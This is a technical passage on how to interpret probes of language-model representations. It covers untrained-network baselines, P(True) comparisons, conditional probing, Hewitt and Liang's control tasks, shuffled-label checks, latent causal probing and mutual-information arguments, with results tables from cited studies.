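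Random weights do so well because they preserve information about the input. At each step, an untrained LSTM mixes the current word's vector with a record of the words before it. The weights are random but fixed, so the same sequence always produces the same vector, and with hundreds of numbers per vector, different sequences almost always produce different ones. The vector for "play" after "they" therefore differs from the vector for "play" after "a". Given enough labelled examples, a probe can learn which patterns go with verbs and which with nouns. Engineers have long used this property in reservoir computing, which trains only a classifier on the output of a fixed random recurrent network.

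Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation. They trained probes to use one word's vector to identify another word a few positions away, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. This fits the effect of cutting the probe's training data, since 400 sentences contain too few word combinations for memorising them to help much with new text. It also supports their conclusion that the trained networks do better at tagging for some reason other than a better record of the neighbouring words. It is less clear what training added, since merely giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts would help a probe trained on few examples.

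The gap in probe accuracy between a trained and an untrained network therefore depends on how much data the probe is trained on. A study that reports the gap for only one amount of data can make training the network look nearly irrelevant or decisive. It is safer to report the gap for several amounts, or to use description length, which takes the amount of data into account.

Probing an untrained network can also help explain differences between layers. Earlier work on translation models found that parts of speech were easier to read from the first layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained networks, where probe accuracy was 93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the architecture, so the pattern alone doesn't show that training puts grammar in the lower layer.

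Neither Nabi nor Yu and colleagues use an untrained network as a control. One of Yu and colleagues' controls does use random weights, but it multiplies the trained model's vectors by a random matrix to compress each one to 64 numbers. The result therefore still depends on what the model learned. Beating this control shows that the compression loses information, but it doesn't show what training contributed.

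### The model's own answer

Researchers often probe for truth or correctness hoping to detect something that the model's output does not reveal, so the probe should be compared with the output. Mishra and colleagues ended each prompt by asking whether the answer was medically correct, and permitted only "yes" or "no" as a reply. Their probe read the vector of the question's last token. The simplest alternative, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "Yes" as its next word, divided by the sum of its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". They also measured how often three sampled replies agreed with the model's most likely one, and how uncertain the model was about each token as it generated a reply.

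The next table averages the AUROCs over the four writing styles.

| Model | Probe | P(True) | Agreement of samples | Token uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

P(True) matches the probe on the two larger models. If the study had reported only the last two columns, the probe would have looked far better than anything available from the output. P(True) was also slightly less sensitive to writing style. Its score fell by 0.063 on average from textbook prose to the other styles, compared with 0.095 for the probe.

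The comparison favoured the probe in two ways. The probe learned from 800 labelled examples, while P(True) used none. Mishra and colleagues also chose the probe's best layer on the test data, so part of its lead of 0.04 or 0.05 on the smaller models may be luck. They consider speed the probe's remaining advantage, because it needs only one pass through the model and no generated text. P(True) needs hardly more, since the model computes the probabilities for the first word of its answer in a single pass over the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the best probe used layer 29 of 32, so stopping the pass there would save three layers.

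The tie probably occurs because, just after a yes-or-no question, the model's vectors already contain the answer it is about to give, and a probe at that point may be reading that answer. Such a probe would not help catch a model that gives answers it has the information to reject. A probe meant for that purpose has to succeed on examples where the model's output is wrong or misleading.

### Upper bounds

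Belinkov describes three sources of upper bounds in the literature: human performance, the best published result, and a dedicated model that learns to predict the property directly from the text. If a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.65 and a dedicated model reaches only 0.66, the text barely determines the property and the probe has extracted nearly all the information available. If the dedicated model reaches 0.95, the text contains much more information about the property than the probe could extract from the vectors.

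An upper bound also lets readers compare a gain with the largest gain possible. In part-of-speech tagging, Zhang and Bowman's language model scored only 3.2 percentage points higher than the untrained network, but if the highest possible accuracy were 98%, that would be about three quarters of the possible improvement.

A text classifier can serve as a baseline or an upper bound for a probe, depending on how powerful it is. Every vector in a language model is a function of the input text, so a good enough text classifier could match any probe. It is normal for a probe to be less accurate than a large network trained for the task, but being less accurate than a word-count classifier is a serious problem for a claim about what the model has computed.

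A dedicated system's score is not necessarily an upper bound, though. Yu and colleagues trained a multilingual version of BERT to predict human judgements of responsibility from their stories. It got 43% right, probably because it had too little data, while GPT-5-mini got 57% without any training on those labels. Human agreement can also be a misleading comparison. The two psychologists who labelled the stories chose the same one of four levels of responsibility or blame in 86.8% of cases, and the researchers then dropped every question on which the psychologists had disagreed. The psychologists therefore agree on all the remaining questions, so their agreement on these doesn't indicate how well a person would do on new ones.

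### Why subtracting a baseline can mislead

The usual way to use a baseline is to subtract it. If R is the representation, B the baseline's features and Perf a measure of the probe's performance, the result is

Perf(R) − Perf(B).

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this subtraction goes wrong when R and B contain different information. For example, a vector might encode part of speech only for words whose tag depends on context. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this vector would do worse than one on the word alone. The difference would be negative, even though the vector contains exactly the information that the word lacks.

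Their remedy, conditional probing, gives the baseline's features to both probes:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The square brackets mean that the two lists of numbers are joined end to end into a single input. In the second probe, a list of zeros replaces R so that both inputs have the same length, though any other constant would work as well.

In an invented example, probes tag 100 words. A probe given only the word gets 92 right. A probe given only the vector gets 60 right, because the vector has lost much of what the word indicates about its tag. A probe given both gets 98 right. Subtracting the word-only score from the vector-only score gives 60 − 92 = −32 points, and a reader might conclude that the vector is useless for tagging. Conditional probing subtracts the word-only score from the score with both, which gives 98 − 92 = +6 points, because adding the vector reduces the errors from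 eight to two.

Hewitt and colleagues measure performance as cross-entropy in bits, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The result then estimates usable information for linear probes. In theory it is never negative, because a probe can give R zero weight and so do no worse than without it. In practice, a negative value means that the probe overfitted its training data or that its training stopped short of the best solution.

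They applied both methods to ELMo, with the embedding layer as the baseline. The values in the table are in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation to the governing word | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
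| Names of people, places and so on | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of the sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Measured by subtraction, layer 2 has 0.04 bits less information about the 17 parts of speech than layer 1. Conditional probing halves this difference because adding the word to a probe that already has the layer's vector contributes 0.04 bits for layer 2 but only 0.02 for layer 1. These contributions are the conditional measure minus the subtraction measure. Layer 2 has lost more of the word's own information about its tag, or has made it harder for a linear probe to read, but it has kept most of the information from context. For grammatical relations, conditional probing reduces layer 1's lead only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so layer 1 does give a linear probe more information about them.

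The sentiment row shows roughly how large the error in these figures is. With ideal probes, the conditional value would be at least as large as the subtracted one, because a probe with both inputs can ignore the baseline. For layer 1 it is 0.01 bits smaller, so differences of that size are not worth interpreting.

RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, has twelve layers above its embeddings, which makes a trend across layers easier to see. Subtracting the baseline suggested that information about part of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that fades is mostly what the embeddings already contained, while the information they could not supply lasts much deeper into the network. The layers also differed less in their information about grammatical relations when the probe was given the word's embedding. For names and sentiment, both methods showed the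 same trend.

Conditional probing is suited to testing whether a representation adds information about a property beyond a baseline. It does not measure whether the property can be decoded at all. If the baseline is the word's own vector, a layer that copied that vector would score zero, even if a probe could predict the property from it accurately.

The baseline could also be the word counts from Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, or P(True), instead of a word vector. On Llama-3-8B the probe only tied with P(True), at 0.77, but the two may have made quite different mistakes. If adding the probed vector to P(True) left the score at 0.77, that would suggest the probe had found nothing beyond the model's answer. A clear rise would show that the vector held evidence about correctness that was not reflected in the answer.

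## Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A baseline changes the probe's input but shows little about how much the probe can memorise from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure this directly.

### How a control task works

A control task has the same sentences, vectors and set of labels as the real task, but assigns the labels at random to word types. A word type is a word as an entry in the vocabulary, so "play" in "they play chess" and "play" in "they saw a play" belong to the same type. For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher takes four steps:

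1. Draw a random tag for each word type.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its context.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on these labels, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random labels are not in the language model's training text, so the model cannot have learned them. The probe can still learn them because each word has the same label in every sentence. To do well, the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and store a separate label for it.

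For example, an invented corpus has two training sentences and one test sentence. Each random label is one of four equally likely tags.

| Use | Sentence | Real tags | Control labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | they play chess | pronoun, verb, noun | noun, determiner, verb |
| Training | they saw a play | pronoun, verb, determiner, noun | noun, noun, verb, determiner |
| Test | they saw a dog play | pronoun, verb, determiner, noun, verb | noun, noun, verb, pronoun, determiner |

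A probe that has memorised all the training labels gets "they", "saw", "a" and "play" right in the test sentence. "Dog" is new, so the probe has to guess and has a one in four chance of being right. The highest expected accuracy is therefore (4 + 0.25)/5, or 85%. In general, the ceiling is the share of test words whose type occurs in the training data, plus the remaining share multiplied by chance accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's best memoriser, a multilayer probe on an untrained network, scored 95.5% on the tagging control, so the ceiling in the Penn Treebank is at least that high.

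Grammatical dependencies need a different control, because the answer is another word in the sentence and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe has less to memorise with three rules than with 45 tags, so selectivity on the two tasks is not comparable.

### The results on ELMo

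The table gives percentages for ELMo's first layer. Dropout and the other limits in the last two columns are ways of restricting the probe.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity with other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | One intermediate layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
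| Part of speech | Two intermediate layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| Dependencies | One intermediate layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependencies | Two intermediate layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Adding an intermediate layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on the control task. The extra capacity helped far more with memorising than with tagging, so the 0.1-point gain is poor evidence that ELMo encodes anything a linear probe misses. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, since its 71.2% accuracy on the control task is far above what guessing would achieve with 45 tags.

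A probe with low selectivity could have reached a high score by memorising, but may not have. For example, an accuracy of 97.3% is well above the 89.9% achieved by giving each word its most frequent tag, so the probe must also be using context. Selectivity also does not measure what share of the accuracy is due to the language model. It can even be negative, because the control task may be easier than the real one.

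*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) also reports negative selectivity. It follows 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. Selectivity stayed negative for a word's distance from the word it depends on, and for its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties depend heavily on the rest of the sentence, whereas recognising the word is enough to solve the control task. For some numerical properties, selectivity was greater than 1. This is possible because those probes were scored by R², which is at most 1 but becomes negative when a probe does worse than always predicting the average, as a control probe can. A selectivity of 1.1 therefore partly reflects how badly the control probe did.

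### Limiting what the probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang tried five ways of restricting a probe. Shrinking the intermediate layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best for tagging. It raised the selectivity of the probe with one intermediate layer from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate labels, but it significantly lowered accuracy on dependencies. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked best on dependencies, but only at certain strengths that are hard to know in advance. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging and helped somewhat with dependencies.

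Dropout was the most popular restriction at the time. It sets a random share of the probe's inputs and intermediate values to zero at each training step, so that the probe cannot depend on any one of them. It made the bilinear probe much more selective, but did not reliably help the multilayer probes and made them slightly less selective on tagging. Dropout probably did not reliably help the multilayer probes because it guards against learning quirks of the training sentences that do not carry over to new ones. Memorised word labels do carry over, because a word has the same control label everywhere. Dropout also leaves all 1,000 units available after training.

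The linear and multilayer part-of-speech probes made different mistakes. The multilayer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe combined separate signals for plurals and proper names in ELMo's vector into a category that ELMo itself had not formed, but they did not test this.

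### Why selectivity reverses the ranking of layers

Studies of ELMo had repeatedly found that part of speech was easier to predict from the first layer than from the second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers to an untrained network that took ELMo's context-free word vectors as input.

| Vectors | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Multilayer probe: accuracy | Multilayer probe: selectivity |
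|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 but 5.4 points more selective on layer 2. The reversal occurs because its control accuracy falls from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2, where words are harder to recognise. The probe may therefore tag better on layer 1 because that layer records the words more clearly, not because it represents part of speech better. Hewitt's post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* notes that the result is consistent with that explanation but does not confirm it. The results on dependencies are mixed, since the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2) and the multilayer probe on layer 2 (1.4 against −1.0).

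The same reasoning applies to the untrained network. The multilayer probe is as accurate on it as on layer 2, but probes memorise words more easily from the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang therefore infer that a probe on layer 2 must get its accuracy from something ELMo learned.

Selectivity is nonetheless a poor way to rank representations. A layer could become more selective just by losing information about which word it encodes, without gaining any about part of speech. Conditional probing avoids this problem by giving the word to both probes. With that method, layer 1's lead on part of speech shrank by half but did not reverse.

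### Objections to control tasks

A lookup table with no trained weights can solve a control task as well as any probe. For each word, it returns the label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, conclude that control tasks are fairly trivial and do not resemble natural language. But the table is given the word, whereas the probe has to recover it from 1,024 numbers. The control is meant to show how closely a particular probe can imitate such a table, and probes differ greatly in this, as the gap between 71.2% and 92.8% shows. The objection is still a reason not to treat the control task as equal in difficulty to the real one.

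Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising a probe for memorising, since memorising words is part of knowing a language. An English speaker has to learn that "dog" is a noun. One reply is that it matters whether the language model or the probe did the memorising. If the language model has grouped nouns together, a probe can learn the group from some nouns and recognise others. A probe that stores each noun's label separately has learned the labels from the treebank. Accuracy on nouns absent from the probe's training data would help to distinguish the two cases. The objection is stronger against choosing the probe with the highest selectivity, because that favours probes that are bad at using word-specific information, even when the language model supplies it.

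Another valid objection is that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label. The control therefore measures how well a probe can memorise one label per word, which isn't enough to label an ambiguous word. Wang and colleagues partly address this problem for properties that depend on neighbouring words. When the probe has to predict how likely a word is after the previous one, they assign a random value to each pair of words. For longer contexts, they assign one to each triple. To memorise these values, the probe has to recognise the context as well as the word.

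Control accuracy also depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with a prompt that makes the language model produce the label. This method scored 74.48% on a control with a random tag for each word, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy can be attributed to the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's results support this doubt, since the same kind of linear probe scored 75.7%, 71.2% and 65.2% on the control, depending on the vectors.

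Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the mistakes on words like "Systems". The multilayer probe made fewer mistakes overall, so they think choosing the linear one would misjudge more of what ELMo encodes. They would use the most accurate probe available, and they replace control tasks with control functions, which remove information from the vector. A later analysis found the two methods nearly equivalent. Selectivity remains useful for a narrower purpose, which is comparing probes that have the same accuracy on the same vectors. If one of them memorises far less, its accuracy is easier to explain by what the vectors contain.

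### Shuffled labels are a different test

Many studies of large language models cite Hewitt and Liang but shuffle the labels example by example. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels for inputs, which leaves out the rule that every occurrence of a word gets the same label. Without that rule, the test no longer measures the probe's ability to memorise.

Suppose a researcher shuffles the yes-or-no labels of 10,000 texts and trains a powerful probe and a weak one on them. The powerful probe memorises all the labels and the weak one hardly any, but both will be right about half the time on 2,000 new texts, because the labels of the new texts are unrelated to those in the training data. Only accuracy on the training examples could reveal the difference between the probes. In a control task, memorising also raises the test score, because words from the training sentences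 return in the test sentences with the same labels.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on seven models to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short texts. When they shuffled the training labels, accuracy on the original test set fell to around 50% at every layer of every model. They took this as evidence that the probes had not learned the concepts on their own. The conclusion does not follow, because a probe that had learned a concept entirely from the real labels would also fall to around 50% when trained on random ones.

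In a more informative test, they compressed each Llama-3-8B vector from 4,096 numbers to 80, so the probe had only 80 weights. Its accuracy on ambition at three layers was still 80% to 88%, compared with 81% to 92% for the full probe. A probe with so few weights has little capacity to memorise thousands of texts. But averaging the model's word vectors from before its first layer gave 87% accuracy, so for texts this short, the words alone provide most of the information the probe needs.

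*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shows how little the shuffled score varies. Its probes sorted the state of the evidence available to a model into three classes. Across 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion weights, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels. Because the shuffled score was close to one third for every model, it cannot be used to tell which probes have the capacity to memorise.

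Some papers compute "selectivity" from such scores. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D. Fixing the answer makes no difference if each question occurs only once, because learning one question's label never helps the probe with another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with a baseline of 0.5000, its control probes averaged between 0.4980 and 0.5020. In both cases, selectivity amounts to accuracy minus a baseline that was already known.

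However, a shuffled-label test can detect faults in the experiment. If some examples appear in both the training and test data with the same shuffled label, or if the researcher used the test labels to choose features, the score tends to rise above chance. Nabi correctly concludes from an AUROC of 0.482 with shuffled labels that the procedure did not create a separation out of noise.

The faults a random-label test can detect depend on how the researcher shuffles the labels. Yu and colleagues shuffled the training labels but kept the true test labels. If a text had appeared in both sets, memorising its random training label would not have helped the probe predict its true label, so the leak would have gone unnoticed. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5 with random labels as a check against contamination. If each example received its own random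 label, near-copies in the training and test data would usually have had unrelated labels, and the AUROC would have been about 0.5 with or without contamination. A researcher can detect such copies by giving each group of near-identical texts the same random label in both sets.

A control can also show that chance is higher than it seems. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed six models for the colours of objects and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses. Only about eight colours were possible, so a probe could do well just by listing common colours. On one Llama model, the probe scored 0.824 on the real labels and 0.882 on the control. On all six models, the control probe did at least as well as the real one, within the margin of error, so the paper rejected six results that would otherwise have counted as successes.

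### Controls for other kinds of input

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A sentence rarely occurs twice, and to make a control task learnable, the researcher has to give a fixed random label to each value of some feature that recurs in both the training and test data.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step, then copied the vector of each generated token into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicted from the vector whether the copy would lead to the right answer. They found that copying early tokens led to the right answer more often than copying late ones, so a probe might just infer the token's position from the vector and predict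 the usual outcome for that position.

Their first control gives every token at a given position the same random label. Averaged over 25 sets of problems, Llama's probes reached an AUROC of 0.615 on this control and 0.836 on the real labels. The control score is above chance, so the vectors contain information about position, and the probe can learn arbitrary labels from it. A second control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among tokens at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The AUROC on this control was 0.552, so position alone explains only a small part of the 0.836.

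Researchers can also make memorising useless by testing the probe only on words that were not in its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for how many times a character occurs in a word, argues that control tasks are unnecessary in this case. The argument is sound for memorising whole words, because the probe has no stored label for any test word and so could do no better than chance on a control task. But the probe could still learn a general rule from its training labels, such as a link between a word's length and the count.

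Relations between words raise a different problem. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, studied attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine how much each word's vector takes from the others. Some methods rank the heads by how well their attention links a verb to its subject, for example. A head may score well simply because it links words that often occur together, and no trained classifier is involved that could have done the memorising. Their controls therefore target the language model's own habits:

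- Random word substitution puts a word into a form that makes the sentence ungrammatical, such as "introduction" for "introduced" in "members introduced legislation".
- Random label matching pairs a word with an unrelated word from the same sentence and labels the pair as, say, verb and subject.

Heads that still find these false relations move down the ranking. With both controls, the top five heads in BERT identified true relations between rarely paired words 9.17 points more often on average, and those in RoBERTa 4.07 points more often. They also found false relations about 12 points less often, but this is weaker evidence because the test used the same two kinds of false relations that had been used to lower heads' rankings. The rankings were also more stable across sentences of different lengths and structures, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 without controls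 and 0.51 to 0.60 with random labels like Hewitt and Liang's.

The substitution control also has a weakness, because it can treat tolerance of bad grammar as memorising. A reader can still tell who introduced the legislation when the verb has the wrong form. A head that links the two words may likewise have detected the relation despite the error, but the control demotes it.

### Changing the rules of the world

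Random labels are usually easier or harder to learn than the real ones, which makes the difference between the two scores hard to interpret. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, instead compare the real labels with labels from an equally complicated alternative world. They trained a model with 350 million weights on a million short programs that move a robot around an 8×8 grid. Each training text contained the program and the robot's starting and final states, but none of the states in between. The probe had to predict these intermediate states, such as the robot's position and direction after the third action.

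A good score could mean that the model tracks the robot, or that it only records the actions and the probe works out where they lead. To separate these possibilities, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, so that "turn right" turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward and "move" turned it right. They computed the hidden states under the new rules and trained a second probe to predict them from the same model's vectors. If the probes work out the results of the actions themselves, they should score equally well under both sets of rules. If the original probe scores higher, the difference must come from what the model learned.

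In their notation, acc(M, M′) is the accuracy when the language model has learned from world M and the probe's labels come from world M′. The contribution of the language model is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M),

which is how much worse the probe would do on the true states if the language model had learned from the other world. Measuring this directly would require training a second language model. But if the other world is at least as easy to probe, in the sense that acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), then

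acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

Computing the right-hand side requires only a second probe. If the right-hand side is positive, so is the language model's contribution. Jin and Rinard also require that acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M), so that the conclusion holds whichever world is the baseline. Permuting the commands satisfies both conditions because the two worlds are symmetrical.

The difference was positive for linear probes and for probes with one or two intermediate layers. It also changed the interpretation of the raw scores. The training texts showed where the robot ended up after six to ten actions, but never after fewer or more. For the states that training never showed, probes with one and two intermediate layers had accuracies of about 52% and 58%, and the model's measured contribution was about 4 and 7 points. For states after six to ten actions, accuracies were lower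 (about 48% and 51%), but the model's contribution was larger (about 12 and 15 points). One possible reason is that the probe can easily work out the robot's position after one or two actions by itself.

A positive difference with one valid alternative world is enough to show that the model contributes something. A difference near zero is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that the two worlds are too similar. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "turn right" and "turn left", the robot's path was usually a mirror image of the original, the labels barely changed, and the measured contribution disappeared.

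The method also requires an alternative world in which the text would have been different. A researcher can create one by rewriting the rules of a program or board game, but parts of speech have no such rules to rewrite. Jin and Rinard ask what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and conclude that any measurement is biased when a task has only one possible right answer. For part-of-speech tagging, researchers therefore still depend on cruder comparisons such as control tasks, or on description length, which includes the difficulty of learning the labels in the score.

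## Should the probe be simple or as powerful as possible?

Choosing a probe by its selectivity favours simple probes, while Pimentel and colleagues prefer the most accurate probe, however complex. These recommendations are based on different ideas of what a probe's score should measure.

### The case for a simple probe

If a probe has little capacity to learn a task by itself, its success is easier to credit to the language model. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trace another argument for simple probes to Alain and Bengio, who wrote an early paper on linear probes. A deep classification network ends with a linear classifier, so its earlier layers have to put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe on an earlier layer measures how close the network has come to producing that form. Language models have a similar last step, which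 turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

However, that step only has to read the next token, and only from the last layer. Training doesn't require a middle layer to make parts of speech linearly separable, so a linear probe may miss information that later layers can use. Simplicity is also hard to define. The number of layers is a poor measure of complexity, because a probe with one intermediate layer can approximate practically any function if that layer has enough units.

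### Probing as mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing is supposed to estimate the mutual information between a vector h and a property Z, I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h). A researcher can estimate H(Z) by counting how common each label is. H(Z|h) is harder to estimate because it depends on the true probability p(z|h) of each label given each vector, which nobody knows. A trained probe approximates this probability with q(z|h).

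For a single example,

−log q(z|h) = −log p(z|h) + log [p(z|h) / q(z|h)].

Averaged over all examples, the left side is the probe's cross-entropy and the first term on the right is H(Z|h). The average of the last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Therefore

cross-entropy = H(Z|h) + KL(p‖q).

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Z|h), which gives

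I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy.

Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit, and that given any vector, one of the two is 90% likely. H(Z|h) is then 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A probe that always gives the likelier label a probability of 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits, which shows that the vectors carry at least 0.36 bits of information about the label. A probe that gives the likelier label 85% has a cross-entropy of 0.48 bits, which raises the bound to 0.52 bits. Both probes have an accuracy of 90%, so you could not tell from accuracy which gives the better estimate.

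A lower cross-entropy always gives a tighter bound, provided that the researcher measures it on enough new examples. On the training examples, a probe could reach a cross-entropy of zero by memorising. Restricting the probe can only loosen the bound, so a probe that learns the task better is better for estimating mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call it a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has learned the task.

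### A lossless representation holds what the sentence holds

This definition has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove. According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with another. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, so they cannot carry more information about parts of speech than S does. Now assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. Some function BERT⁻¹ then turns the vectors back into the sentence, and the inequality applies a second time:

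I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Z;S).

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure how far English sentences determine parts of speech, and the result would be the same for every lossless model.

Pimentel and colleagues thought the assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues have since proved it for decoder-only Transformers, the left-to-right kind that includes GPT-2 and Llama, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). The components of such a model are smooth functions of its weights. For any two prompts, the weights that give both the same final vector therefore make up either the whole space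 of weights or a subset with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the whole space by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights fall outside the zero-volume subset with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. A search through about five billion pairs of real prompts found no pair with the same vector.

The proof does not cover BERT, which uses context from both directions, but it applies to networks with random weights. A Transformer therefore has the same amount of mutual information before and after training, so this measure cannot show what the model has learned.

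The theorem also changes how to interpret a failed probe. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. This is right if the text determines the property and the vector depends on the whole text. Saying that such a vector "lacks" the property can then only mean that the probes could not extract it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats recovering the text as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

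Extracting information from a language model's vectors can require running the model itself. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers a prompt one token at a time, by running the model on candidate tokens until the resulting vector matches the observed one. Given the vectors at every position, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. A probe that reconstructed the sentence this way and then ran a good tagger on it would be very accurate on almost any layer, but that wouldn't be evidence that the language model had computed any grammatical information.

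### BERT against static vectors in eleven languages

Since the total amount of information is no longer of interest, Pimentel and colleagues measure how much a vector adds to something simpler. A control function c removes information from the vector. In their experiments it recovers which word the vector stands for and replaces the vector with a context-free one for that word. The gain is

G = I(Z;h) − I(Z;c(h)) = H(Z|c(h)) − H(Z|h).

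To estimate it, they train one probe on each kind of vector and subtract one probe's cross-entropy from the other's. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as subtracting a baseline.

Pimentel and colleagues used a multilingual version of BERT and treebanks in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The context-free vectors came from fastText, which has a separate set for each language. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about part of speech, in bits. Because of rounding, gains can differ by 0.01 from the difference between the columns.

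| Language | Training words | BERT | fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
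| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

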